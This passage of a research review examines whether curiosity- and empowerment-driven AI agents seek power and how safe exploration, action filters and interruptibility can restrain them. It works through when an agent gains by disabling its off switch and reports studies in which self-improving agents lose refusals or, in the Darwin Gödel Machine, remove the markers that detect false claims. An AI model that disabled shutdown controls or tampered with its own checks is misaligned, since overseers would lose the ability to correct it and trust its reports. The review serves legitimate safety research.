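Suppose the agent expects to live for ten more steps and earn 0.6 at each. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually doesn't change what an agent does, but here it lowers the value of living without changing the value of dying.

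Prediction error, expected information gain and empowerment can't fall below zero. If death counts as zero, an agent with one of these drives can't do better by dying, and it does worse if it could still earn any reward. Other drives work by reducing a penalty. A homeostatic agent with an empty battery, for example, gets a negative reward at every step, so it would prefer death if death counted as zero. A designer could avoid this by treating death as a permanently empty battery, but the agent would then have a strong reason to protect itself.

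Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die might destroy itself once it became capable enough, before it could become dangerous. They add that such an agent would also be a safety risk, since it might, for instance, provoke people into destroying it if it couldn't switch itself off.

They also find that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety the longer it survives. Suppose an agent thinks its surroundings are equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it thinks there is only an 11% chance that they are dangerous. It can't learn from its own death, so all its direct experience points towards safety. Such an agent might underestimate the chance that someone will switch it off, and so have less reason to prevent it. It could still learn about the danger in other ways,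 such as by seeing people switch off other machines.

These results are about ideal agents that no computer can run. In ordinary systems, what happens when an agent dies depends on how engineers write the training program. This was true of the curious game-playing agents in Burda and colleagues' experiments, which avoided dying.

### The dark room problem

Some theories of the mind, including active inference, describe people and animals as trying to minimise surprise. An obvious objection, known as the dark room problem, is that they would then find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

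An agent that only minimised surprise would choose a room that is always dark over a busy street. A standard measure of surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits for an observation with probability $p$. If the agent is equally likely to see any of eight things on the street, it gets 3 bits of surprise each time it looks. In the room it soon expects darkness with certainty, so it gets none.

A common reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects, and some expectations are built in. Suppose a designer gives a robot a fixed expectation that its battery will be full 90% of the time. A full battery gives 0.15 bits of surprise and a low one 3.32 bits. The robot will leave the dark room to recharge, however well it has learned to predict the dark. The theory can also include a separate preference for observations that reduce uncertainty, which would give the agent a reason to look around first.

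The reply explains why animals don't sit in the dark until they starve, but it doesn't rule out a dark room with a charger. An agent that stayed there wouldn't want territory or new experiences, but it could still have a reason to keep people out, because they can disturb it. If someone opens the door at random one moment in ten, the agent averages 0.47 bits of surprise per moment. It can reduce this to zero by locking the door. An agent that planned further ahead might also want to protect its power supply and keep away anyone who might break the lock.

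Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem, because it depends on people not removing its delusion box. An agent driven by curiosity for information gain would instead leave the dark room as soon as it had nothing more to learn there, which makes it more useful but also brings it into contact with more people.

### Comparing the drives

In the table below, "proved" means the answer follows mathematically from the definition or from a simple model. "Observed" means researchers saw it in small simulated agents, and "argued" means it rests on informal reasoning. The last column shows whether the agent could get what it wants by withdrawing from the world or blocking it out.

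| Drive | Gains from survival? | Gains from more resources? | Gains from controlling people? | Gains from shutting out the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Yes, if it has any options (proved) | Yes, if they add outcomes it can observe (proved) | Yes, if people can interrupt it (proved for a simple off switch) | Only if outside noise blurs the results of its actions (argued) |
| Prediction error | Usually (observed in games) | Yes, if they bring new or random things (argued) | Sometimes, but unpredictable people are also a source of reward (argued) | Yes, if it has a source of noise (observed) |
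| Information gain | Yes, while it has more to learn (argued) | Yes, for experiments (argued) | Sometimes, to experiment on them or prevent interruptions (argued) | No, it ignored noise and kept exploring (observed) |
| Learning progress | Yes, while it can still improve (argued) | Yes, for new things to learn (argued) | Sometimes, for the same reasons as information gain (argued) | Little, because it can't get much better at predicting noise (argued) |
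| Surprise minimisation | Depends on how it scores death (argued) | Enough to keep its surroundings stable (argued) | Yes, if they disturb it (argued) | Yes (argued) |
| Homeostasis | Depends on how it scores death (argued) | Up to its set level, plus reserves (argued) | Yes, if they threaten its supplies (argued) | Only if the world disturbs what it regulates (argued) |

The case for power-seeking is strongest for empowerment, but empowerment isn't quite the same as power as Turner and colleagues define it. Suppose two buildings each have two corridors and two rooms. In the first building, each corridor leads to a different room, while in the second, the agent can reach either room from either corridor. The agent can end up in either room in both buildings, so its empowerment is the same. By Turner and colleagues' measure, it has more power in the second building because it can choose its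 route and its destination separately.

The observed results show game characters avoiding death, agents watching noise and one agent ignoring it, but no agent taking control of people. The claims about people come from the off-switch calculation and from reasoning about what more capable agents would do.

### When a drive becomes a threat

A self-directed agent would deliberately take power from people only if several conditions held. It would have to plan far enough ahead for control to be worth the effort, and its world model would have to include how people affect it. It would also need some way to affect people, and a drive that could still give it more reward after it took power.

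A simple example shows how planning ahead and unlimited drives work together. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward at each step, and there is a 1% chance at each step that someone switches it off for good. It could spend 20 steps disabling the switch, during which it would earn nothing and could still be switched off. These are its expected total rewards:

| Agent | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
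|---|---|---|
| Plans 50 steps ahead | 39 | 25 |
| Plans 500 steps ahead | 98 | 393 |
| Plans 500 steps ahead but has only 30 units left to earn | 26 | 25 |

Disabling the switch benefits only the agent with a long horizon and plenty of reward left to earn. But if disabling it took one step, all three agents would benefit. The agent that plans 50 steps ahead would earn 49 units of reward instead of 39, and the one with 30 units left to earn would get 30 instead of 26. Short horizons and limited drives protect people only if taking control is slow or requires the agent to give up a lot of reward.

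Not every drive is limited in this way. Information gain should eventually run out, but empowerment and prediction error may never do so.

The agent's world model doesn't need a concept of a person, or even of death. Martin and colleagues show that an ideal agent can plan around its death without explicitly representing it. A robot might learn only that its observations often stop after a certain kind of moving object reaches a certain panel. That could be enough to make it block the object.

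An agent's ability to affect people depends on its equipment and access. A program built to explore a sealed simulation can't lock anyone out, even if it plans years ahead. One with money and internet access could pay people to help it, and one that can copy itself has another way to avoid being switched off. Tarsney's analysis suggests that an agent's incentive to take power grows sharply if it has a real chance of near-complete control, and is harder to predict if other people and systems can resist it.

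An agent can also harm people without meeting all these conditions. An agent that cuts off a town's water to see what happens needs no plan beyond that experiment. The assistants that Yang and colleagues tested disempowered bystanders while planning only a few steps ahead.

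## Can an agent explore without irreversible harm?

An agent that cuts off a town's water to see what happens can restore the supply later, but it can't bring back anyone who died without it. An agent that learns only from its own mistakes has to make each one at least once. To avoid irreversible harm, it must learn about the danger some other way, such as from a person, a backup plan that someone has already tested, or a world model that is accurate about such dangers.

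### Why many guarantees assume reversible mistakes

Proofs about learning agents usually show that an agent's performance will approach some good standard. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of these proofs assume, explicitly or not, that the agent can recover from any error. Under that assumption, the agent can try everything, because good performance later makes up for early mistakes. But a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

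Some researchers make every mistake recoverable by returning the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, as a video game does. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to leave out irreversible harm is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present state. By that standard, a robot that has wrecked one of its arms succeeds if it does as well as a one-armed robot can.

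Without some extra assumption, no agent can be guaranteed to explore without irreversible harm. Plaut and colleagues show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it has tried one, and by then it can't switch.

Small risks also add up when an agent repeats them. If an action has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm and the agent tries it 500 times, the chance that it causes the harm at least once is

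$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Many guarantees concern average performance, which can hide a high chance of catastrophe. Suppose an agent takes a 1% risk on 1,000 steps out of a million. Its average risk per step is only 0.001%, but its chance of avoiding disaster throughout is about 1 in 23,000. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore judges an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and aims for the total risk the agent adds to go to zero, not just the average.

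### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about agents with a very general guarantee. Whatever computable environment $\nu$ such an agent is in, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, its policy $\pi$ eventually does as well as possible:

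$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t) \to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the agent's expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. This standard is lenient because an agent that has fallen into a trap only has to do as well as the best policy could from inside the trap.

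Even so, the guarantee makes it certain that, in the long run, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. This includes events such as the agent's own destruction or a fire in its owner's kitchen.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose a robot has pulled a red lever ten times and never pulls it again. In some computable environment, everything up to now would have looked the same, but the eleventh pull would bring maximum reward forever. The robot would never become optimal in that environment, so it wouldn't have the guarantee. It must therefore pull the lever an eleventh time, then a twelfth, and so on. The same goes for every plan it could carry out in any kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time, the robot will eventually be destroyed.

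The theorem assumes that no course of action in the agent's real environment leads towards maximum reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent already getting the maximum would have no reason to try anything else. Cohen and colleagues add that their results cover all existing agents that have the guarantee, even if the assumption is false.

A kitchen fire is "accessible" if the robot keeps returning to some recognisable situation, such as standing at a working stove, where a fixed routine of a certain length would start a fire with at least some fixed probability above zero. The fire becomes "inaccessible" if someone removes the stove, the robot loses the use of its arms, or the danger shrinks towards zero. For example, if the risk started at 1% and the owner made the stove safer after every attempt, halving the risk each time, the total chance of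 a fire would stay below 2% however often the robot tried.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent's loss of the ability to destroy itself "incapacitation", because an advanced agent that can't do even that has lost a great deal of ability. They compare this to a mental hospital taking away patients' pens. But if the event is a kitchen fire, the owner wants the agent to be unable to cause it. The theorem is therefore compatible with keeping an agent safe by restricting what it can reach.

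The theorem also gives no timescale, and it doesn't apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height. He never tried, so he could never be sure that he wasn't missing out. AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises expected reward, can make the same choice. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, though that time may never come. After the second action gives no reward at step 100, the agent estimates the chance that it ever will at about 1 in 103. Trying again would reduce the agent's expected value from 0.5 to less than 0.46, so it stops.

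Few engineers need an agent that becomes optimal in every computable environment. The theorem is mainly a reason not to ask for that guarantee.

### Whether the theorem covers curious agents

The theorem covers agents that explore to find reward, so it doesn't automatically apply to an agent that values exploration for its own sake. It does apply to a curious agent that also seeks reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe one called Inq in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq makes "expeditions" designed to teach it as much as possible about its environment, and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. The theorem applies to Inq because Inq has the guarantee.

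A purely curious agent has no reward to miss, so the proof doesn't apply to it. It can stop after ten pulls if it has nothing more to learn from the lever. Its danger depends on the kind of curiosity. Suppose a lever gives random results and has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm per pull. An agent rewarded for prediction error might pull it 500 times and almost certainly cause the harm. An agent rewarded for information gain might stop after 20 pulls, which gives an 18% chance of harm.

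But a rich environment has many levers. If the second agent pulls 25 different levers 20 times each, it also makes 500 dangerous pulls, and the chance of harm is again 99.3%. Losing interest protects people only if there are few dangerous things to be curious about. Wanting to keep learning gives an agent a reason to avoid its own destruction, if it recognises the danger in time, but not to avoid harming people.

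### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' alternative is an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it wants to learn something, it lets a mentor choose the action and watches what happens. The rest of the time it does whatever it expects to bring the most reward. Its chance of handing over to the mentor at any moment is

$$\beta = \sum_{m} \sum_{k<m} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m} V_{m,k}\right\}$$

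Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information that the agent, $k$ steps ago, expected to gain by letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily it asks, and the fraction in front keeps the total from exceeding 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the term for a single step adds 0.1 to the chance of asking if Mentee expects to gain 2 bits, and 0.5 if it expects to gain 10 bits. Expected information gain, which would lead a curious agent to investigate, thus leads Mentee to ask for help.

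Mentee's chance of handing control to the mentor goes to zero, and in the long run it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. These guarantees hold because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a lot from the mentor, it would eventually gain more information than there was to gain. The guarantees require Mentee to consider the true environment and the mentor's true policy as possibilities from the start, and they don't cover agents that look further and further ahead over time.

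Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than the mentor. It also got more than Inq and two other agents, all three of which explored until they fell into traps.

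Mentee handed over to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. At that rate, a robot that takes one action per second would hand over about 1,900 times in an eight-hour day. The mentor in the experiment also already knew every trap, and that knowledge is usually missing in a new environment.

A person could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the person can recognise every danger in time, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. They argue for Mentee because people can avoid dangers they wouldn't recognise. For example, a cook may never have mixed two particular cleaning products because it never occurred to her, and might not see the danger if a robot proposed it.

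Mentee can still cause a disaster when it isn't exploring. If it wrongly believes that an action is safe and rewarding, it will take that action without asking. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim only that its exploration is safe.

### How much help an agent needs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent cannot be sure of avoiding catastrophe if it asks a mentor a few questions at the beginning and then acts on its own. If the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

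In the worst case, there are many kinds of situation, and the agent can't infer the safe action in one from the safe action in another. If there are 1,000 kinds and the agent asks about 100 of them, it has to guess roughly 900,000 times over a million steps, and about half of those guesses are wrong. If each wrong guess has a 0.025% chance of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe is practically certain.

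An agent can do much better if similar situations call for similar actions and the mentor's behaviour isn't too complicated to learn. It then follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks the mentor when the present situation is too different from any it has asked about before. Plaut and colleagues extend this result to agents that also want reward, and describe the extended result as possibly the first proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in a dangerous, unknown environment without resets. The agent doesn't need to know the dangers in advance.

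However, the agent may have to ask very often. For $T$ steps and situations described by $n$ numbers, the limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

For a million steps, leaving out the other factors in the limit, this gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

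These are rough upper limits, not forecasts, and training on existing data first could reduce them considerably. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

The proof concerns agents that seek reward. A curious agent looks for unfamiliar situations, which are where this method requires it to ask for help. It would probably ask often until it ran out of new things to explore.

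### Capping the expected cost

Designers can also limit how much harm an agent risks. In constrained learning, the agent receives a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and has to keep the expected total cost within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

As before, $\gamma$ discounts later steps. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as a cost. An agent that starts with no knowledge also can't be sure of staying within the budget while it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that the most relevant guarantees of this kind assume the agent already knows a safe policy, observes the costs and periodically returns to its starting point.

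*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also starts from a policy that is already safe. The method tracks the safety cost so far and pessimistically estimates the further cost of falling back on the safe policy. The agent stays within its cost budget in every training episode with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure the designer accepts. It can also try unsafe behaviour inside its world model, where it harms nobody.

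Even an agent that keeps to its budget can cause irreversible harm. If a disaster has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode, the agent is allowed to take a 1% risk of disaster in each episode. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster over 500 episodes is 99.3%. To limit the total risk, a designer has to shrink the budget as the number of episodes grows.

*ActSafe* (2024) compares agents exploring a simulated pendulum. One explored purely to learn about it. Another also sought information but avoided anything that might be unsafe under pessimistic predictions from its world model. Both covered the range of possible states well, but only the purely exploratory agent broke the safety limits. A third agent, which relied on the world model's average predictions instead, was also unsafe. The results suggest that safety limits needn't make exploration much less thorough, at least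 in a simple task where someone has already defined the limits.

### Blocking unsafe actions

An action filter sits between the agent and its motors. It lets safe commands through and replaces an unsafe command $u^{\text{nom}}$ with the closest safe one:

$$u^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u^{\text{nom}} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of commands the robot can carry out that meet the safety condition. The filter works equally well with a curious agent because it doesn't depend on why the agent wants to do something. But it requires a specification of which states are unsafe and a model of how commands affect the robot's motion.

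Checking only whether a robot is safe now isn't enough, because it may already be unable to avoid an accident. Suppose a robot is heading for a staircase 5 metres away and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. At 4 metres per second it needs 4 metres to stop, but at 5 metres per second it needs 6.25, so it can no longer avoid falling. *SAFTER* (2026) distinguishes present safety from recoverability, and requires a backup manoeuvre that stays safe throughout and ends somewhere the robot can remain safe. Enforcing this directly takes a lot of computation, since a filter that checks 120 directions at 20 future moments has to evaluate 2,400 conditions.

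*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a filter that accepts states from which a backup policy will probably return the agent to safety. Its guarantee limits the total risk from repeated steps, but only over a period chosen in advance. To keep the total at 1% over 500 steps, for example, the filter could allow a risk of 0.002% at each step. The guarantee also assumes that the agent starts in a safe region and that the backup policy can keep it there indefinitely.

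*SafeExplorer* (2026) shows that agents can keep falling when their recovery policy is unreliable. The policy recovered the robot 97–100% of the time in two simulated walking tasks, but only 70–91% of the time with a four-legged robot called Ant. Two existing methods that relied on recovery failed on Ant, as did a standard learning method without it. These methods had 38,000 to 55,000 falls. The agents kept returning to states from which recovery failed, so they never learned to avoid them.

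*SafeExplorer* introduces a method that reached the target score in all ten Ant runs, with about a tenth as many falls as the other methods that used recovery (3,800 compared with 38,000). Thousands of falls do no lasting harm in simulation, but they would if a real robot were carrying boiling water.

Even a good recovery rate may not be enough when failure is permanent. If each recovery succeeds 97% of the time, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 74%, and if each succeeds 91% of the time, it is 39%. A curious agent would tend to seek states that the recovery policy was not trained on, so recoveries could succeed less often than they did when the designers measured them.

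### Penalising side effects and lost options

A filter needs a list of unsafe states, but nobody can list everything that a household robot shouldn't break. A side-effect penalty instead compares an action with doing nothing. One common form is

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda \sum_i \big|\, Q_i(s_t, a_t) - Q_i(s_t, \varnothing) \,\big|$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could still achieve some other goal $i$, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a curious robot would learn 3 bits by smashing a vase, and one of the other goals is to have the vase on the shelf. Smashing it lowers that value from 1 to 0. If $\lambda$ is 5, the robot gets 3 − 5 = −2 and leaves the vase alone.

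The designer doesn't have to forbid smashing vases, but the list of other goals has to include something that depends on the vase. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, such as opening a locked cupboard, which lets the robot achieve more. This helps prevent the robot from gathering power, but it also discourages a curious agent from finding new things to do. And if the robot has never seen anything like a vase, it may not predict that the vase will break.

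An agent can sometimes learn which changes are permanent without causing them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that uses the order of events. If whole eggs always come before broken ones in the agent's records, the agent can infer that breaking an egg can't be undone. This works only for changes already in the records.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines estimates of reversibility with rollback of harmful steps, and claims to reduce catastrophic actions by more than 99%. If that cut a 1% risk per try to 0.01%, the chance of harm after 500 tries would fall from 99.3% to about 5%, but after 50,000 tries it would be back to 99.3%. Rollback also needs an environment that allows it, so it could restore a deleted file from a backup but couldn't undo a kitchen fire started by a robot.

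Low empowerment is another warning sign, because an agent about to get stuck usually has few options left. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes penalising moves that lead to low empowerment, so that a robot avoids states it probably can't recover from. Nobody has to list those states in advance, but the robot needs a reasonable estimate of what its actions can do. Rifel plans to test the idea on a simulated pendulum and then on a robot arm with forbidden zones, but so far gives only the results he expects.

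The measure covers the robot's options, not people's. A robot that smashes a vase keeps nearly all its options, so the warning doesn't go off. But in the earlier off-switch example, the agent had 1.5 bits with a working switch and 2 bits without one, so a warning level of 1.75 bits would make it treat the switch as a danger. Changing the robot's drives so that it values people's options would help, but the penalty would also have to include people's empowerment.

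### Learning that ignores interruptions

As a last resort, a person can press a button to interrupt the agent. But an agent that learns from experience may learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside, so it gets nothing. Going out therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have it carry boxes.

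Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as part of the task:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the behaviour imposed on it, such as standing still. $I(s)$ indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the chance that the agent then obeys. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes such agents as learning about the environment "without learning the interruption pattern".

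Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step and $s'$ is the next state. The formula uses the best action available in the next state, even if an interruption makes the agent do something else. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next, so interruptions affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify Sarsa to avoid this. They also prove that an ideal agent for deterministic environments can be safely interruptible.

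Their proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, and therefore that every mistake is reversible. It also requires the agent to keep exploring every action in every state. If people always interrupted the agent at the edge of a cliff, it would never learn what happens there. To prevent this, $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 and rise towards 1, which means the agent sometimes ignores the button.

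In one version that meets the conditions, the chance that the agent ignores the button in a given state is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to that state. It is 50% after four visits, 10% after 100 and 1% after 10,000. A designer can make the chance smaller, but the proof no longer holds if it is zero. The button is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar states, which a curious agent seeks out. Where a mistake could be permanent, it would be wiser to make the agent always obey, even though it may then never learn the best policy.

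Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has chosen the right reward and only needs to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns about that reward. A curious agent's reward depends on its observations, so an interruption can change the reward itself. If people press the button unpredictably, an agent rewarded for prediction error might learn to provoke them into pressing it. An empowerment-driven agent would still have its usual reason to disable the button, unless its designer also left interruptions out of the empowerment calculation.

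## What agents given freedom have done, and whether their safeguards held

Most tests of the safeguards described so far used small simulated agents. Language-model agents are far more capable, and people already give them access to email accounts, code and the internet. But very few of them are driven by curiosity or empowerment, and in most known incidents the agent was working on a task a person had assigned. Those incidents are only indirect evidence about self-directed agents, and experiments in which nobody assigned a task provide more direct evidence.

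### Agents with no assigned task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six commercial language models in a loop, three times each. Szeider told each model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model ended each cycle by writing itself a note that started the next one. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run code or act on anything outside the loop.

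In seven of the 18 runs, the models gave themselves projects. OpenAI's o3 began with how ants find food, devised an algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark hazards, and wrote a simulation. It then found four bugs by working through the code step by step. In four runs, the models experimented on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its memory. In the other seven runs, the models mostly wrote philosophy about their own nature. What the agents did depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

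No model asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep going after the session ended. The lack of requests is mildly reassuring because the models could have asked the operator for more tools, but they had no obvious way to outlast the session. Eighteen runs are also too few to rule out such behaviour. Even if 15% of runs normally included a request for more capabilities, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 18. The prompt also described the model as designed for "continuous exploration", so it was partly following instructions when it explored.

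In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents four sets of realistic public-service records to work on, covering a city's participatory budget, hospital staffing, a college course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each set contained unfinished work that the agent was allowed to handle, such as a review awaiting a decision. The files changed only if the agent changed them, so there were no new events for it to respond to. Ten models each had up to 50 turns per run. In 1,800 of the runs, the prompt was as open as "Do what you want."

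The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, they wrote nothing and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. Across these runs and another 600 with an assigned task, the agents spent more than a quarter of their turns re-reading files. An agent rewarded for information gain would get almost no reward for re-reading, so we would not expect a curious agent to behave this way.

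In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. These agents had no way to ask for one, so some may have looked more passive than they would in an office.

Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents tested their limits in only 0.7% of turns, mostly by reasoning about blocked software libraries and rarely by trying to escape. The same models did this more often in an almost empty sandbox, averaging 0.87 turns per run compared with 0.34 when they had records to read, though the size of the difference depended on the exact wording of the prompts. An agent that behaves well when it has plenty to look at may therefore behave differently when it has nothing to do.

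Passivity can be an advantage. A European university used the test to choose an admissions assistant and picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because nothing it wrote contradicted the records. More active models made more mistakes. When prompted to see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on the unfinished business in 87% of runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Many of the ten models were small, and none was among the most capable available in late 2026, so newer agents may show more initiative.

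Other studies found little initiative. In *OpenLife* (2026), agents in an open world at first did almost nothing except react, and as more agents joined, they reacted to one another. They started little on their own, partly because they lacked the machinery for sustained work and had almost no way to earn anything in that world. Training on tasks may also discourage exploration. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents were given no task and had 100 steps to explore each of three environments. Further training on tasks reduced one small model's average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%.

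We can learn little from these results about how an agent with a strong drive would behave. The models had no task, but they also had no intrinsic reward. They had learned to continue human writing and answer requests, and mostly kept doing so. Researchers can add some self-direction, as in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), where the agent takes prompts and feedback from a user but sets its own task. Training a model to set its own tasks gives it more self-direction.

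### Agents that train or rewrite themselves

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on puzzles it invented. The model proposes a small program, a computer runs the program to find the correct result, and the model then tries to work out a missing part, such as the input or the output. It gets one reward for solving puzzles and another for proposing useful ones:

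$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts in which the model solves the puzzle. A proposed puzzle earns a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, 0.125 if it solves it seven times, and nothing if it always or never solves it. This reward roughly approximates learning progress, which makes the system one of the language-model systems most similar to an autotelic agent. Its goals are still narrow, since every puzzle is about code.

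The training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 without any tasks written by people. But a version based on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, sometimes produced worrying text. In one example, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

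The sentence is weak evidence of a wish for power. The model earned more for puzzles it usually failed, so it may only have been describing a hard puzzle. It had also learned from human writing, which contains plenty of similar boasting. The model did not try to act against anyone in the example.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used standard sets of harmful requests to test models trained with the Absolute Zero method. Every model responded less safely after the training. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even though the training data the models made for themselves contained nothing openly harmful. A computer-using agent that planned its own practice also stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

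Self-chosen tasks may not be the cause, because ordinary further training can also weaken a model's refusals. Some of the Absolute Zero models also started as base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants, so they had fewer safe behaviors to lose. The results still show that an agent can lose a safeguard without anyone attacking it and without developing a motive to remove it, so safety checks can become outdated as a system changes.

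Shao and colleagues saw larger losses in safety in agents that had assigned tasks and kept the same underlying model but changed their memory or way of working. One agent stored lessons from its past programming work. Another automatically searched for a better workflow and settled on writing three answers and choosing among them. It tended to choose more detailed answers, which made harmful programs more complete.

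| What changed | Harmful coding requests refused before | Refused after | Refused after a corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The corrective prompts told the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to consider safety when it combined answers. Each prompt recovered only about a quarter of what the agent had lost.

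A single event can also change an agent's behaviour. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 it was no longer behaving safely. It was pursuing its assigned goal of satisfying customers, but had learned a bad way to do it.

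Agents that rewrite their own code can also exploit the way they are scored. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which repeatedly modifies a coding agent and tests the results. The system raised the agent's score on a test of software repairs from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. The system was pursuing the score it had been assigned, and the researchers had left it able to alter the detector. They noticed the change because the system kept a record of its modifications.

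### Measuring an agent's influence

If empowerment leads agents to seek power, it would help to measure how much influence an agent has. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to do this from records of what agents read and did. Like Yang and colleagues, they base the measure on the actions an agent actually takes:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[\, I(a_t ; s_* \mid s_t) \,\big]$$

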